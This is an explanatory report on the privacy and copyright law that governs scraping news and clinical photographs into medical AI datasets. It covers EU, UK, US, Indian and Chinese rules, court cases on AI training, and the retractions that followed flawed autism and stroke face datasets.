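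A laboratory in Munich that downloads the same dataset becomes a controller for its own copy. According to the EDPB, a scraper and a developer who later uses the scraped data are separately responsible, unless they planned the work together. European users therefore can't assume that a dataset is lawful for them just because its makers were beyond the regulators' reach.

Regulators have extended the GDPR furthest in the case of Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold police forces a search engine that uses one picture of a person to find others. Clearview had no office in the EU, but the Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022. They reasoned that the GDPR applied because a search can combine pages published over many years into a record of someone's life, which amounts to monitoring. In 2024 the Dutch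 regulator fined Clearview another €30.5 million, partly for building the database without a legal basis and failing to inform the people in it.

The decisions did not stop Clearview. The French regulator imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it complied with the first order. The Dutch regulator said it was looking at whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. If regulators struggle to enforce their decisions against a well-known company, they are unlikely to pursue a few researchers abroad over several hundred photographs.

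Clearview's purpose also differs from that of a medical dataset. Its software measured faces so that customers could identify strangers, and face measurements used this way are special category data. ERVQA's makers measured no faces and built no tool for finding people. The decisions still confirm that a photograph on an open web page remains personal data, and that a scraper needs a legal basis to collect it.

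### The AI Act's ban on face scraping

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. The ban covers placing these systems on the market, putting them into service for this purpose, and using them. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

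Most medical datasets fall outside the ban because nobody uses them to recognise people. The European Commission said in its February 2025 guidelines that the ban does not cover collections of faces used to train or test models if the people in them are not identified. It also would not cover a team that collects photographs by hand, without an AI system. The ban could apply if a company used AI to gather hospital photographs indiscriminately and built a tool to match patients' faces. The GDPR applies whether or not the ban does.

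### What national regulators advise

National regulators have been more willing than the AI Act's drafters to address ordinary scraping. The Dutch regulator advised in May 2024 that scraping by private organisations and individuals is almost always illegal. It reasoned partly that a purely commercial interest could not be legitimate, a view the Court of Justice rejected five months later in a case about a tennis association.

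The French regulator was more permissive in guidance from June 2025. It accepts that developers can rely on legitimate interests for scraping, but expects them to exclude sites that object and sites with particularly sensitive content, such as health forums. Although a news site is not a health forum, searching it only for pictures of patients yields the same kind of information.

### The digital omnibus

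The GDPR may soon change. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus, on 19 November 2025. It would narrow the definition of personal data, define scientific research, and add an article confirming that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests.

The Council, which represents the member states, first resisted these changes and then partly accepted them. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the apparent removal of both definitions in March 2026. In April the member states also opposed the article on AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they agreed a position that restored it as Article 88bis. The Council kept the existing definition of personal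 data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

Observers disagree about how much Article 88bis would allow. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make processing in the context of AI automatically lawful, with no meaningful safeguards. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes a less drastic change, in which developers would still rely on the GDPR's existing legal basis and people would keep a right to object.

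Either version would make it easier for the Munich institute to find a legal basis, but the institute would still need an exception to use Renner's health data. White reports that the Council also wants to allow sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. The Commission's original exception covered sensitive data that remains in a dataset even though the developer tried to avoid collecting it. That exception would not help a team that sets out to find pictures of patients.

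The amendments are not yet law. The Council must negotiate with Parliament, and Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. That date may slip. *Digital Omnibus*, by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its talks because of a split in its largest political group. A separate package of AI Act changes moved faster and reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

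### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it, so a British team would follow much the same steps. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 contains a research exception for health data. The research must be in the public interest, have suitable safeguards and not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. A British institute could therefore defend a small, closed collection more easily than an open one with recognisable faces. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a broad definition of scientific research that includes commercial work.

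The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interests was the only available legal basis for training generative AI on scraped personal data under current practices. It wants developers to explain why they couldn't obtain the data in another way, for example from publishers who had collected it openly and could license it. ERVQA's makers would have found this hard to explain, since their photographs came from publishers.

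The ICO also fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the decision the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the ICO had jurisdiction and sent the case back.

### The United States

The best-known American health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. Its privacy rule applies to health insurers, most care providers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and contractors who handle patient data for them. It does not apply to newspapers or to researchers who copy photographs from them.

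Under HIPAA, a hospital can make a record anonymous by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including full-face photographs and comparable images. A hospital could not release Renner's photograph under this method, but a scraper could publish the same photograph from a news site without breaking HIPAA.

A television case shows the difference. NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital let a crew from the ABC network film in its emergency department for the series *NY Med*. The crew filmed one patient who was dying and another in severe distress, without written authorisation from either. In 2016 the hospital paid $2.2 million to settle with the federal health department, but HIPAA did not apply to ABC. The department also advised hospitals that they need patients' authorisation before letting a crew film them, even if the crew will blur their faces later.

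State laws fill part of the gap. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private organisations to get a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. The law does not cover ordinary photographs, so a team that only saves and labels them is probably safe, but running software that measures the faces is riskier. The law may not apply if the relevant conduct takes place mainly outside Illinois. Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading IBM's collection of Flickr photographs, which included face measurements, but in 2022 a federal court in Seattle ruled for both companies on that ground.

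Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is closer to the GDPR. It requires consent to collect health data beyond what is needed for a service the person requested, and it covers both companies and non-profits that do business in the state or target its residents. It exempts information from widely distributed media only if the organisation has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made it public. A photograph that Renner never agreed to would not clearly qualify. The Act also exempts public-interest research that an ethics committee has approved and oversees, which gives researchers another reason to seek review. California's privacy law is looser because it exempts information from widely distributed media even if the person did not publish it.

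### India

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. The Act generally allows personal data to be processed only with consent or for one of a short list of legitimate uses, and it has no special category for health data. It excludes personal data that the person made public, or that someone else had a legal duty to make public. It gives the example of a woman who shares her data on social media while blogging.

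A newspaper has no legal duty to print a patient's photograph. The exclusion would therefore cover a patient's own post, and perhaps a picture that the patient arranged for a newspaper to publish, but not one taken without asking the patient. The Indian and European rules are similar in this respect, and neither supports the claim that anything in Google Images is free to use.

Indian researchers can qualify for an exemption more easily than European ones, however. The Act does not apply to processing necessary for research if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the researchers follow government standards. The standards, published in November 2025, include using only necessary data and keeping it secure. A benchmark like ERVQA is not used to make decisions about the patients in it, so it could probably qualify, although openly publishing their faces would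 be hard to reconcile with using only necessary data.

The Act did not bind Ray and colleagues when they built ERVQA in 2024, because most of its duties begin in May 2027 under the government's timetable. India's 2011 rules on sensitive data apply to companies and similar bodies, and exclude anything freely available in the public domain. The team therefore probably broke no Indian data protection law by collecting the photographs, whether or not the patients had agreed to be photographed.

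## Is it lawful to copy news photographs into a dataset?

Copyright protects the photographer or publisher, so a dataset maker can meet every data protection duty to the patient and still infringe copyright. In the United States, the EU and the UK, researchers can probably copy news photographs lawfully for their own non-commercial analysis. They have much less freedom to publish the copies, and companies that train products on the photographs run a greater risk of infringement.

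### Who owns a news photograph?

In most countries, copyright in a photograph begins when someone takes it. The copyright belongs to the photographer or, if the photographer is on a newspaper's staff, usually to the newspaper. Paul Renner, the injured baker, has no copyright in the photograph of himself on the hospital trolley, though he would own the copyright in a selfie.

A newspaper that prints an agency's photograph often has only a licence to print it, so it may be unable to give a research team permission to copy it. The team would have to find the credit line and ask the agency, which may in turn need to ask a freelance photographer. Copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the photographer's death in the EU and the UK, and for 60 years after publication in India, so waiting for it to expire is impractical for pictures of modern hospitals.

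Each country's law covers the copying that happens there. Indian law applied when the ERVQA team downloaded its pictures in India, but German law applies if a laboratory in Munich downloads the same pictures.

### Which steps count as copying?

Saving a photograph from a search page, storing it on a shared drive and resizing it for annotators each make a copy. Uploading it to a commercial model makes another copy on a company's computers.

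Ray and colleagues tested Google's model on ERVQA with zero, one and three worked examples. Each example came with its own picture, as did the question itself, so asking one question in all three settings meant sending seven pictures. If the team ran all 4,355 questions this way, it uploaded about 30,000 copies to Google from a collection of a few hundred pictures.

Publishing the image files involves a further right, because copyright owners also control distribution to the public.

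### Credits, disclaimers, paywalls and watermarks

In *Renckhoff* (2018), the EU Court of Justice rejected several common justifications for reusing online photographs. A German pupil had downloaded a photograph of Córdoba from a travel website for a school presentation, which the school then posted on its own site. The court held that the school needed the photographer's permission, even though the travel site did not restrict downloading and the pupil had credited it, because posting a new copy took away his control over where the picture appeared.

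Crediting a photograph does not replace permission to copy it, although most Creative Commons licences make credit a condition of permission. A disclaimer of ownership is even less useful, because copying can infringe copyright whether or not the copier claims to own the work.

Using only photographs that are not behind a paywall helps in the EU and the UK, where the copyright exceptions for research require lawful access, but it does not give anyone the right to republish them.

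Leaving out watermarked pictures does not mean the rest are free to copy. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protection cannot depend on a notice or any other formality. An ethics committee approved the second mpox dataset, MSLD v2.0, as fair use, but this did not protect its makers against the photographs' owners, because a committee cannot license other people's photographs.

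### What US courts have decided about AI training

To decide whether copying is fair use, American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the copier took, and the effect on the market for that work. When they consider purpose, they ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

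Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025, both in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use, which was not fair. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but mainly because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

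The AI developer lost the third case. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. ROSS's contractor used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with passages from judgments. The finished search engine showed users only the judgments, which are in the public domain.

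On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, treated the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with their owner. ROSS had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

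Observers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the decision does fair use a disservice. The court stressed that ROSS's system was not generative, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

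The same appeals court had ruled more favorably to copying in April 2026. UpCodes, a company that runs a searchable website of building codes, had copied whole technical standards that local governments had made part of their law. The owner of the standards asked for an order to take them down. A lower court refused, and the appeals court upheld the refusal because UpCodes was likely to win on fair use, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Another firm, Sterne Kessler, attributes the decision to UpCodes' distinct purpose of telling people what the law is, and to the owner's failure to prove that it was losing its market.

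None of these cases concerned photographs or a dataset that researchers publish for others. The two California rulings don't bind other judges, and the Third Circuit's decisions bind only the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

### A non-commercial test set

Suppose an American university copies 300 agency photographs of hospital scenes to test AI models and doesn't charge for the results. Its purpose is quite different from the agency's, which is to sell pictures that illustrate the news. The Supreme Court made this comparison central in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), which concerned a Warhol portrait based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. The foundation lost on this factor because it had licensed the portrait for much the same purpose as the photograph, to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. The university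 isn't illustrating anything, so this factor probably favours it.

The nature of the pictures matters less. They are published and record real events, which helps the university, but the photographer's choices of framing and timing are creative.

The university has to copy each picture whole, because part of a photograph would be a poor test of whether a model understands the scene. American courts have accepted complete copies when the purpose requires them, as they did for thumbnails in image search results. The trial judge in the ROSS case, Stephanos Bibas, also considered how much of the copied material the public could see. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, this factor favoured ROSS because none of the headnotes appeared in its final output. The same reasoning would help a university that keeps its pictures on its own servers and hurt one that offers full-size copies for download.

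Market harm is the hardest factor to predict. A few hundred unpaid licences would cost an agency little, but courts also ask what would happen if everyone copied this way. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because the company could have bought a licence. Picture agencies also sell licences to AI developers. Shutterstock, for example, has licensed pictures to OpenAI.

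Judges disagree on whether lost fees for AI training count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them, but Bibas found in February 2025 that ROSS had harmed a potential market for legal training data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticises Bibas for treating market harm as the most important factor, because more recent Supreme Court decisions do not rank the factors.

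The university would probably win if it did not share the pictures. The US Copyright Office similarly said in a draft report of May 2025 that non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the system cannot reproduce parts of the works. Publishing the photographs would be much riskier, because anyone could then take an agency's picture from the dataset without paying.

If a dataset's creator loses an infringement case and the owner registered the copyright in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 300 registered photographs, the ordinary minimum would be $225,000. A court must waive these damages if employees of a non-profit educational institution made the copies and reasonably believed that their use was fair, but this exception does not cover start-ups.

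### A commercial training set

Suppose a company scrapes 100,000 news photographs to train a system that monitors hospital wards and alerts nurses. Its use of the photographs is commercial, but the alerts don't compete with them. This lack of competition is the company's best answer to the ROSS ruling, and *Bartz* supports it. The company could not rely solely on the fact that its system produces no pictures, because ROSS's search engine produced no headnotes either.

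The company's position is weaker on the market for licences, because picture agencies want customers like it and it has copied enough photographs for the fees to matter. A court would probably also ask how it got the pictures and why it has kept them, since Alsup considered Anthropic's library separately from its training. Copying from open news pages is easier to defend than downloading from a pirate site, but a permanent archive that staff can use for any future product needs its own justification.

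A company that trained an image generator on the same photographs would be in a worse legal position. Publishers might use its artificial hospital scenes instead of agency pictures, the kind of competition that worried Chhabria. A generator that made only practice material for doctors would be less of a threat to the agencies.

The size of a dataset does not determine whether copying is lawful. A small dataset can still infringe if its maker competes with the copyright owner. The infringement ruling against ROSS covered only 2,243 headnotes, which editors try to keep under 800 characters each.

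### The EU's exceptions for text and data mining

EU law has no general fair use rule, but a 2019 directive created two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and trends.

The research exception covers universities, other research organisations and cultural institutions such as museums. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. The organisation needs lawful access to the material, which can include pages that anyone may read for free. It can keep its copies securely for research, including to let others verify the findings. Publishers cannot block this use by contract.

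Anyone, including a company, can use the general exception if they have lawful access to the material. They may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires. Rights holders can opt out, but for material online they must object in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice. Many news sites use robots.txt, a file that gives instructions to automated visitors. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting these objections.

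A team that saves pictures from Google Images can easily miss a publisher's objection, because it may never look at the publisher's instructions. The same agency photograph may also appear on ten news sites, with only some of the publishers objecting. To rely on the general exception, the team would have to check each source and record what it found on the day it copied the picture.

Both exceptions fit the automated work on a hospital dataset better than the manual work. Running a model on the photographs is automated analysis, but a doctor looking at a photograph and writing a question about it is not. The institute in Munich could argue that writing the questions is part of preparing the analysis, but it is unclear how far a court would accept this.

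Neither exception allows the institute to put the photographs on the web. German law lets non-commercial researchers share copies with a defined group for joint research, and with individuals who are checking the quality of the research, but they must stop sharing once the work is finished. The institute could therefore give Renner's photograph to a partner university for joint research, but could not offer it for public download.

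### Kneschke v LAION

The best-known European case on dataset building concerns a photograph that Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, supplied to a stock agency. The agency displayed a watermarked copy on its website. In 2021 LAION downloaded that copy to check whether the picture matched its description, then published the link and the description but not the picture. Kneschke sued LAION over the download.

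The Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It held that building a dataset can be scientific research even if the discoveries come later, when others use the dataset. It considered LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies used it too. The court also found no proof that a company had controlled LAION's work.

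The agency's terms prohibited automated copying, but they were written in ordinary English. The Regional Court suggested that this might count as a machine-readable objection, since modern software can interpret such language, but it did not have to decide the question. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal and found that LAION could rely on both exceptions. It held that Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could reliably interpret the objection. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

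The Hamburg courts' decisions are encouraging for the institute in Munich, whose free dataset is much smaller than LAION's. They are less useful to a company. An objection written in plain language may also carry more weight against copying done in 2026 than against copying done in 2021. The courts considered only LAION's own download, so they did not decide whether someone who follows the links may train a model on the pictures.

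### The United Kingdom

British law allows copying for automated analysis if the only purpose is non-commercial research and the researcher has lawful access to the work. A contract cannot override this right. The researcher must credit the source unless that is impractical, and cannot pass a copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission. A British university could therefore test a model on its own computers, but uploading the photographs to OpenAI or Google would arguably count as passing them on.

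Britain's copyright exception for reporting current events excludes photographs, because Parliament wanted to protect the market for news pictures. So neither a dataset maker nor a rival newspaper can rely on it to copy a press photograph.

In December 2024 the British government proposed allowing commercial AI training unless rights holders objected, as the EU does. Musicians, writers and publishers opposed the plan, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. A company that trains a product in Britain still needs a licence or another exception.

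### India

India's Copyright Act allows fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research". This is the ERVQA team's best defence for downloading and studying the photographs. An openly published dataset is harder to describe as private use, and the Act has no separate exception for text and data mining. When the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024, the judge listed fair dealing as one of the questions to decide.

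In December 2025, a committee set up by the Indian government proposed that AI developers be allowed to train on any work they could lawfully access, with no right for rights holders to refuse. Once developers commercialised their systems, they would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would divide the money among the rights holders. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, disagreed and wanted an exception for text and data mining.

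The plan would help a company that wants to train on news photographs, since the company would no longer have to find each photographer. It would help a team like ERVQA's less, because the proposed licence is for training and may not cover publishing a test set. Patients would gain nothing, since the royalties would go to copyright owners.

### What link-only release changes

A dataset maker who publishes only links does not distribute copies of the photographs. This avoids the most serious copyright problem in a public dataset and makes fair use easier to argue in the United States.

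EU law generally allows people to link to a picture that its owner has put on an open page. If someone posted the picture without permission, liability depends on what the person linking to it knew or should have known. In *GS Media* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that people who link without seeking profit are liable only if they knew, or should have known, that the posting was illegal. It presumed that people who link for profit know this. A university dataset could include a link to a pirated agency photograph by mistake, but the university could not safely keep the link after the agency complained.

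American courts disagree about whether a web page infringes copyright by embedding a picture from another site. The appeals court for the western states looks at whose server holds the file, but some judges in New York have rejected that test. A dataset that only lists the addresses of pictures doesn't display them, so its maker has a stronger defence. The maker could still be sued for encouraging infringement, for example by supplying a download program and recommending the pictures for commercial products.

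The links do not undo the earlier copying. LAION had to defend its download in court even though it had published no photographs. India's law exempts storage to provide links, but only if it is transient or incidental and the owner has not expressly prohibited it. ERVQA's annotators needed the pictures long enough to write and check more than a thousand questions, so that storage is hard to call transient. The photographs that Ray and colleagues printed in their paper need a separate justification.

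Everyone who follows the links makes a new copy and needs a legal basis for it. A university in Hamburg may be able to rely on the research exception, while a company in London that uses the same list to train a product may be infringing copyright. Releasing only links therefore shifts much of the legal risk to users, who often know less about the pictures than the dataset's maker does.

### ThoughtMed-1M

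A much larger dataset, ThoughtMed-1M, comes from Radiopaedia and Figure 1, the two websites where clinicians share cases. According to *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition*, released in September 2026, researchers in China and New Zealand collected every publicly accessible Radiopaedia case from 2005 to 26 December 2025, a total of 219,558 images from 64,493 cases. They also searched Figure 1 with 12 terms and collected 7,671 images from 4,453 posts, along with up to 20 comments per post.

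The team gave the images and the clinicians' text to an OpenAI model, which wrote questions and answers about them. Other models refined and checked the results, leaving 1,018,472 question-and-answer pairs. The team used these to train a model, FOLTMed, which averaged 85.4% on 42 sets of medical questions, compared with 82.4% for ChatGPT 5.2.

In the paper's acknowledgements, the team admits that it had not obtained or confirmed formal permission when it prepared the paper. It is now asking both websites for permission. The paper still describes ThoughtMed-1M as the largest publicly available dataset of its kind, but in the meantime the team has suspended access to the questions and answers, the links to the original cases, the program that retrieves them and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Even editors and scientific reviewers have lost access, so outsiders cannot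 check FOLTMed's results.

Radiopaedia's public *Terms of Use*, last reviewed in August 2022, state that the site is not intended as "an imaging data-set for Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence research". Radiopaedia also prohibits bulk downloading by script and asks people with a legitimate need for many cases to get in touch. It had enforced these rules before, when its community director, Drjermy, posted a complaint on Hugging Face, *Copyright infringement*, about another dataset scraped from the site.

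Radiopaedia's terms of use allow people to use selected material for teaching and other non-commercial education, but not to copy entire sections of the site, and taking every public case goes well beyond that. The team might point to the site's Creative Commons licence, which normally allows non-commercial copying and adaptation if users credit the source and share the result on the same terms. But *Creative Commons Licence* on Radiopaedia describes a modified version and refers readers to the terms of use.

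It is less certain that the terms bind someone who only browses the site. Radiopaedia says that browsing creates an agreement, but American courts often require evidence that the visitor had reasonable notice of the terms and accepted them. If the team had worked at a European university, the research exception might have overridden the ban on scraping. A company relying on the EU's general exception would have to respect a valid objection, and Radiopaedia could argue that its plain-English objection was valid because software could read it by December 2025. China's copyright law lets researchers copy published works for scientific research, but only in small quantities and without publishing the copies, so it probably would not cover 227,229 images.

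Figure 1's *Community Guidelines* describe case sharing as a way for healthcare professionals to exchange information about patients in their direct care, and prohibit identifying details. A 2016 appendix to its *Terms of Service* requires contributors in Spain, Sweden, Turkey and several other countries to get the patient's express consent before taking and sharing a picture, and to explain the purpose and consequences of using it. A doctor who told a patient in 2016 that colleagues would discuss the case probably did not mention training a commercial-scale AI model.

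Questions generated from the clinicians' text may still infringe its copyright. ROSS's contractor also turned professional summaries of court judgments into questions, and the trial judge found infringement where the questions closely matched the summaries but not the judgments themselves. A question that takes only a medical fact from a Radiopaedia case should be safe, since nobody owns facts, but one that repeats the radiologist's wording may not be.

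It is also unclear whether the model's weights contain copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of memorised song lyrics. The answer for FOLTMed may depend on whether it can reproduce text from its training cases.

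Getting permission would be complicated even if both websites were willing. Radiopaedia owns the text that clinicians contribute, but the clinicians keep the rights to their images and only license them to the site. If Radiopaedia asks to use their material more widely, its terms say contributors can't unreasonably refuse, and Radiopaedia can decide for those it cannot reach. The team may therefore need Radiopaedia to contact the contributors behind more than 64,000 cases.

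## What happened when scraped medical datasets were challenged?

The makers of ThoughtMed-1M suspended access to it themselves. Two other datasets stayed in use until outsiders complained. One contained photographs of children, half of them labelled autistic, and the other photographs of people who had supposedly had a stroke. Journals have since retracted dozens of papers, but in June 2026 researchers were still publishing work based on the children's photographs.

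### The autism face dataset

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs of children from what he described as "websites devoted to the subject of autism". He added photographs of other children from elsewhere on the web and posted the collection on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share datasets for training models. The collection had more than 2,900 pictures, half of them labeled "autistic".

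Kaggle later removed the dataset for breaking its terms of service, according to a comment Piosenka posted there in May 2022. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive and shared the link on Kaggle, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* (2025). Other users posted copies, two of which were still on Kaggle in late 2025 and disappeared after The Transmitter asked Google about them.

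In autumn 2025, Springer Nature's research integrity team was dealing with two suspect papers when it found that both had used Piosenka's pictures. A computer scientist had reported one of the papers for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can be a sign of machine-written text. The team searched the publisher's other publications and decided to retract 38 papers, conference papers and book chapters. It planned to take down all but one of them, leaving only a retraction note and details such as the title and authors.

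The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset.

### The maker's defence

When a Kaggle user objected to the lack of consent, Piosenka replied that all the pictures were publicly available. He asked how anyone could "be more ethical than to try to foster early detection" and treatment of autism. Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, told The Transmitter that the relationship between facial features and autism is a valid research subject, because a fetus's face and brain develop at about the same time.

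The dataset could help autistic children only if its labels were right. Dorothy Bishop, a neuropsychologist at Oxford, pointed out that nobody can confirm whether any of the children are autistic without knowing who they are. Doctors diagnose autism by assessing behaviour, and a child pictured on an autism website might be a patient's sister or a model in a stock photograph. Bishop added that varied poses, expressions and lighting would make any real facial differences harder to detect. Alvares doubted that the families had agreed to take part in research, and said a proper study would need consent, confirmed diagnoses and a large, tightly controlled set of pictures.

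Many papers still reported high accuracy, but the dataset's make-up suggests how a model could score well without recognising autism. According to *Towards Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children With Autism*, a 2022 paper that its journal has since retracted, boys outnumbered girls about three to one in the pictures labelled autistic, while the other group had roughly equal numbers of each. Labelling every boy autistic and every girl not autistic would be right about 62.5% of the time. The two groups also came from different websites, so a model might learn differences in photographic style, much as models trained on scraped mpox pictures relied on more than the rash.

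Researchers could have known about these problems years earlier. *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children* (2021) warned that the autism pictures came from Facebook groups and other online sources, and that about 89% of the children were white. The study instead used pictures of clinically diagnosed children from a rehabilitation centre.

### More publishers act

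Soon after Springer Nature acted, PLOS One republished one paper without the children's faces on 16 December 2025, then removed the whole article a week later, according to its *Retraction* (2025). The same day, it removed a second paper, whose authors said they had relied in good faith on what they considered standard practice in AI and computer science, according to a second *Retraction* (2025).

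Other publishers followed during 2026:

- Elsevier removed a paper on eye-gaze analysis in March. Bidwe, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Removal notice to “Leveraging hybrid model of ConvNextBase and LightGBM*, are listed as its authors, and told the journal they had been unaware of the concerns.
- Frontiers retracted two papers in May. The authors of a face classification paper disagreed, according to Frontiers in Psychology's *Retraction* (2026), while those of the robot therapy paper agreed, according to Frontiers in Robotics and AI's *Retraction* (2026).
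- Wiley and the Institution of Engineering and Technology retracted a paper in August and redacted the children's pictures, as their *RETRACTION* (2026) explains.
- MDPI retracted three papers between August and October. It removed one to protect the identities of the people in the dataset, according to the notice for Akter, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *RETRACTED*.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) took the milder step of adding expressions of concern to 25 articles, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). These notices warn readers but leave the paper in place. In 2023, Wiley had also retracted two papers that used the dataset, but as part of an unrelated investigation.

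Together these make nearly 50 retractions, if Springer Nature has completed all 38. Some of the notices do not name the dataset, so the total is approximate. The number of papers that publishers have not acted on is also unclear, because The Transmitter's figure of 90 was a minimum.

Most of the publishers cited both the unconfirmed diagnoses and the lack of evidence of consent. In *Retraction of* (2025), for example, the editor of *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, objected to the lack of any documented clinical history, ethical oversight or consent. The notices therefore do not show whether a publisher would retract a paper for missing consent alone.

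The retractions did not stop new papers. In June 2026, a month after Frontiers retracted the two papers, another of its journals published *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The team used a Kaggle copy of 2,936 pictures, accessed in January, and reported 96.2% accuracy on 200 test pictures. The paper's concluding discussion of limitations covers the dataset's size and diversity, but not whether anyone had confirmed the diagnoses or asked the parents for permission.

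### Stroke Faces

The dataset known as "Stroke Faces" contained 1,024 pictures that its creator said showed "different patients". Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) found that they included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, all more than once. The creator had described the pictures as "collected from google images", according to the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde, in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*

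Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and his doctoral student Alexander Gibson ran reverse image searches on the pictures. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that can look like a stroke. Doctors need to tell the two conditions apart quickly, and a model meant to help them do so could learn to confuse the two if it was trained on these labels.

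In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper that used Stroke Faces and another set of faces to train a model to detect strokes in real time. After Retraction Watch contacted the publisher in 2026, the journal added an editor's note about the reliability of the data. Smut Clyde reports that a second stroke paper received the same note in May, but that paper used the other set of faces.

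The journal retracted the first paper on 29 June. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), the editors could no longer verify the dataset through its original source. They also noted that faces were identifiable, the diagnoses were unconfirmed and there was no information about ethical oversight. They removed the article's contents to protect the people shown.

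Getting the dataset itself taken down was harder. Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but it stayed up. He then matched four of its pictures to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Several appeared to show a girl who, he said, had consented to appear in the journal. Barnett alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle about copyright, and the dataset was gone by July.

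In this case a copyright complaint worked after a complaint about accuracy had failed, although Creative Commons had warned that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy. It depended on a copyright owner who was willing to complain. Parents who photographed their autistic child could make the same complaint if they knew the pictures were in a dataset. A patient in an agency's photograph would have to persuade the agency to act.

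### Why consent and accuracy failed together

The girl's photographs show how the ethical and scientific problems are connected. The people who published them in the dental paper knew who she was, what she had agreed to and what condition she had. Whoever added the photographs to Stroke Faces left that information out, so researchers who downloaded the dataset could not tell that she had agreed only to journal publication or that she had Bell's palsy.

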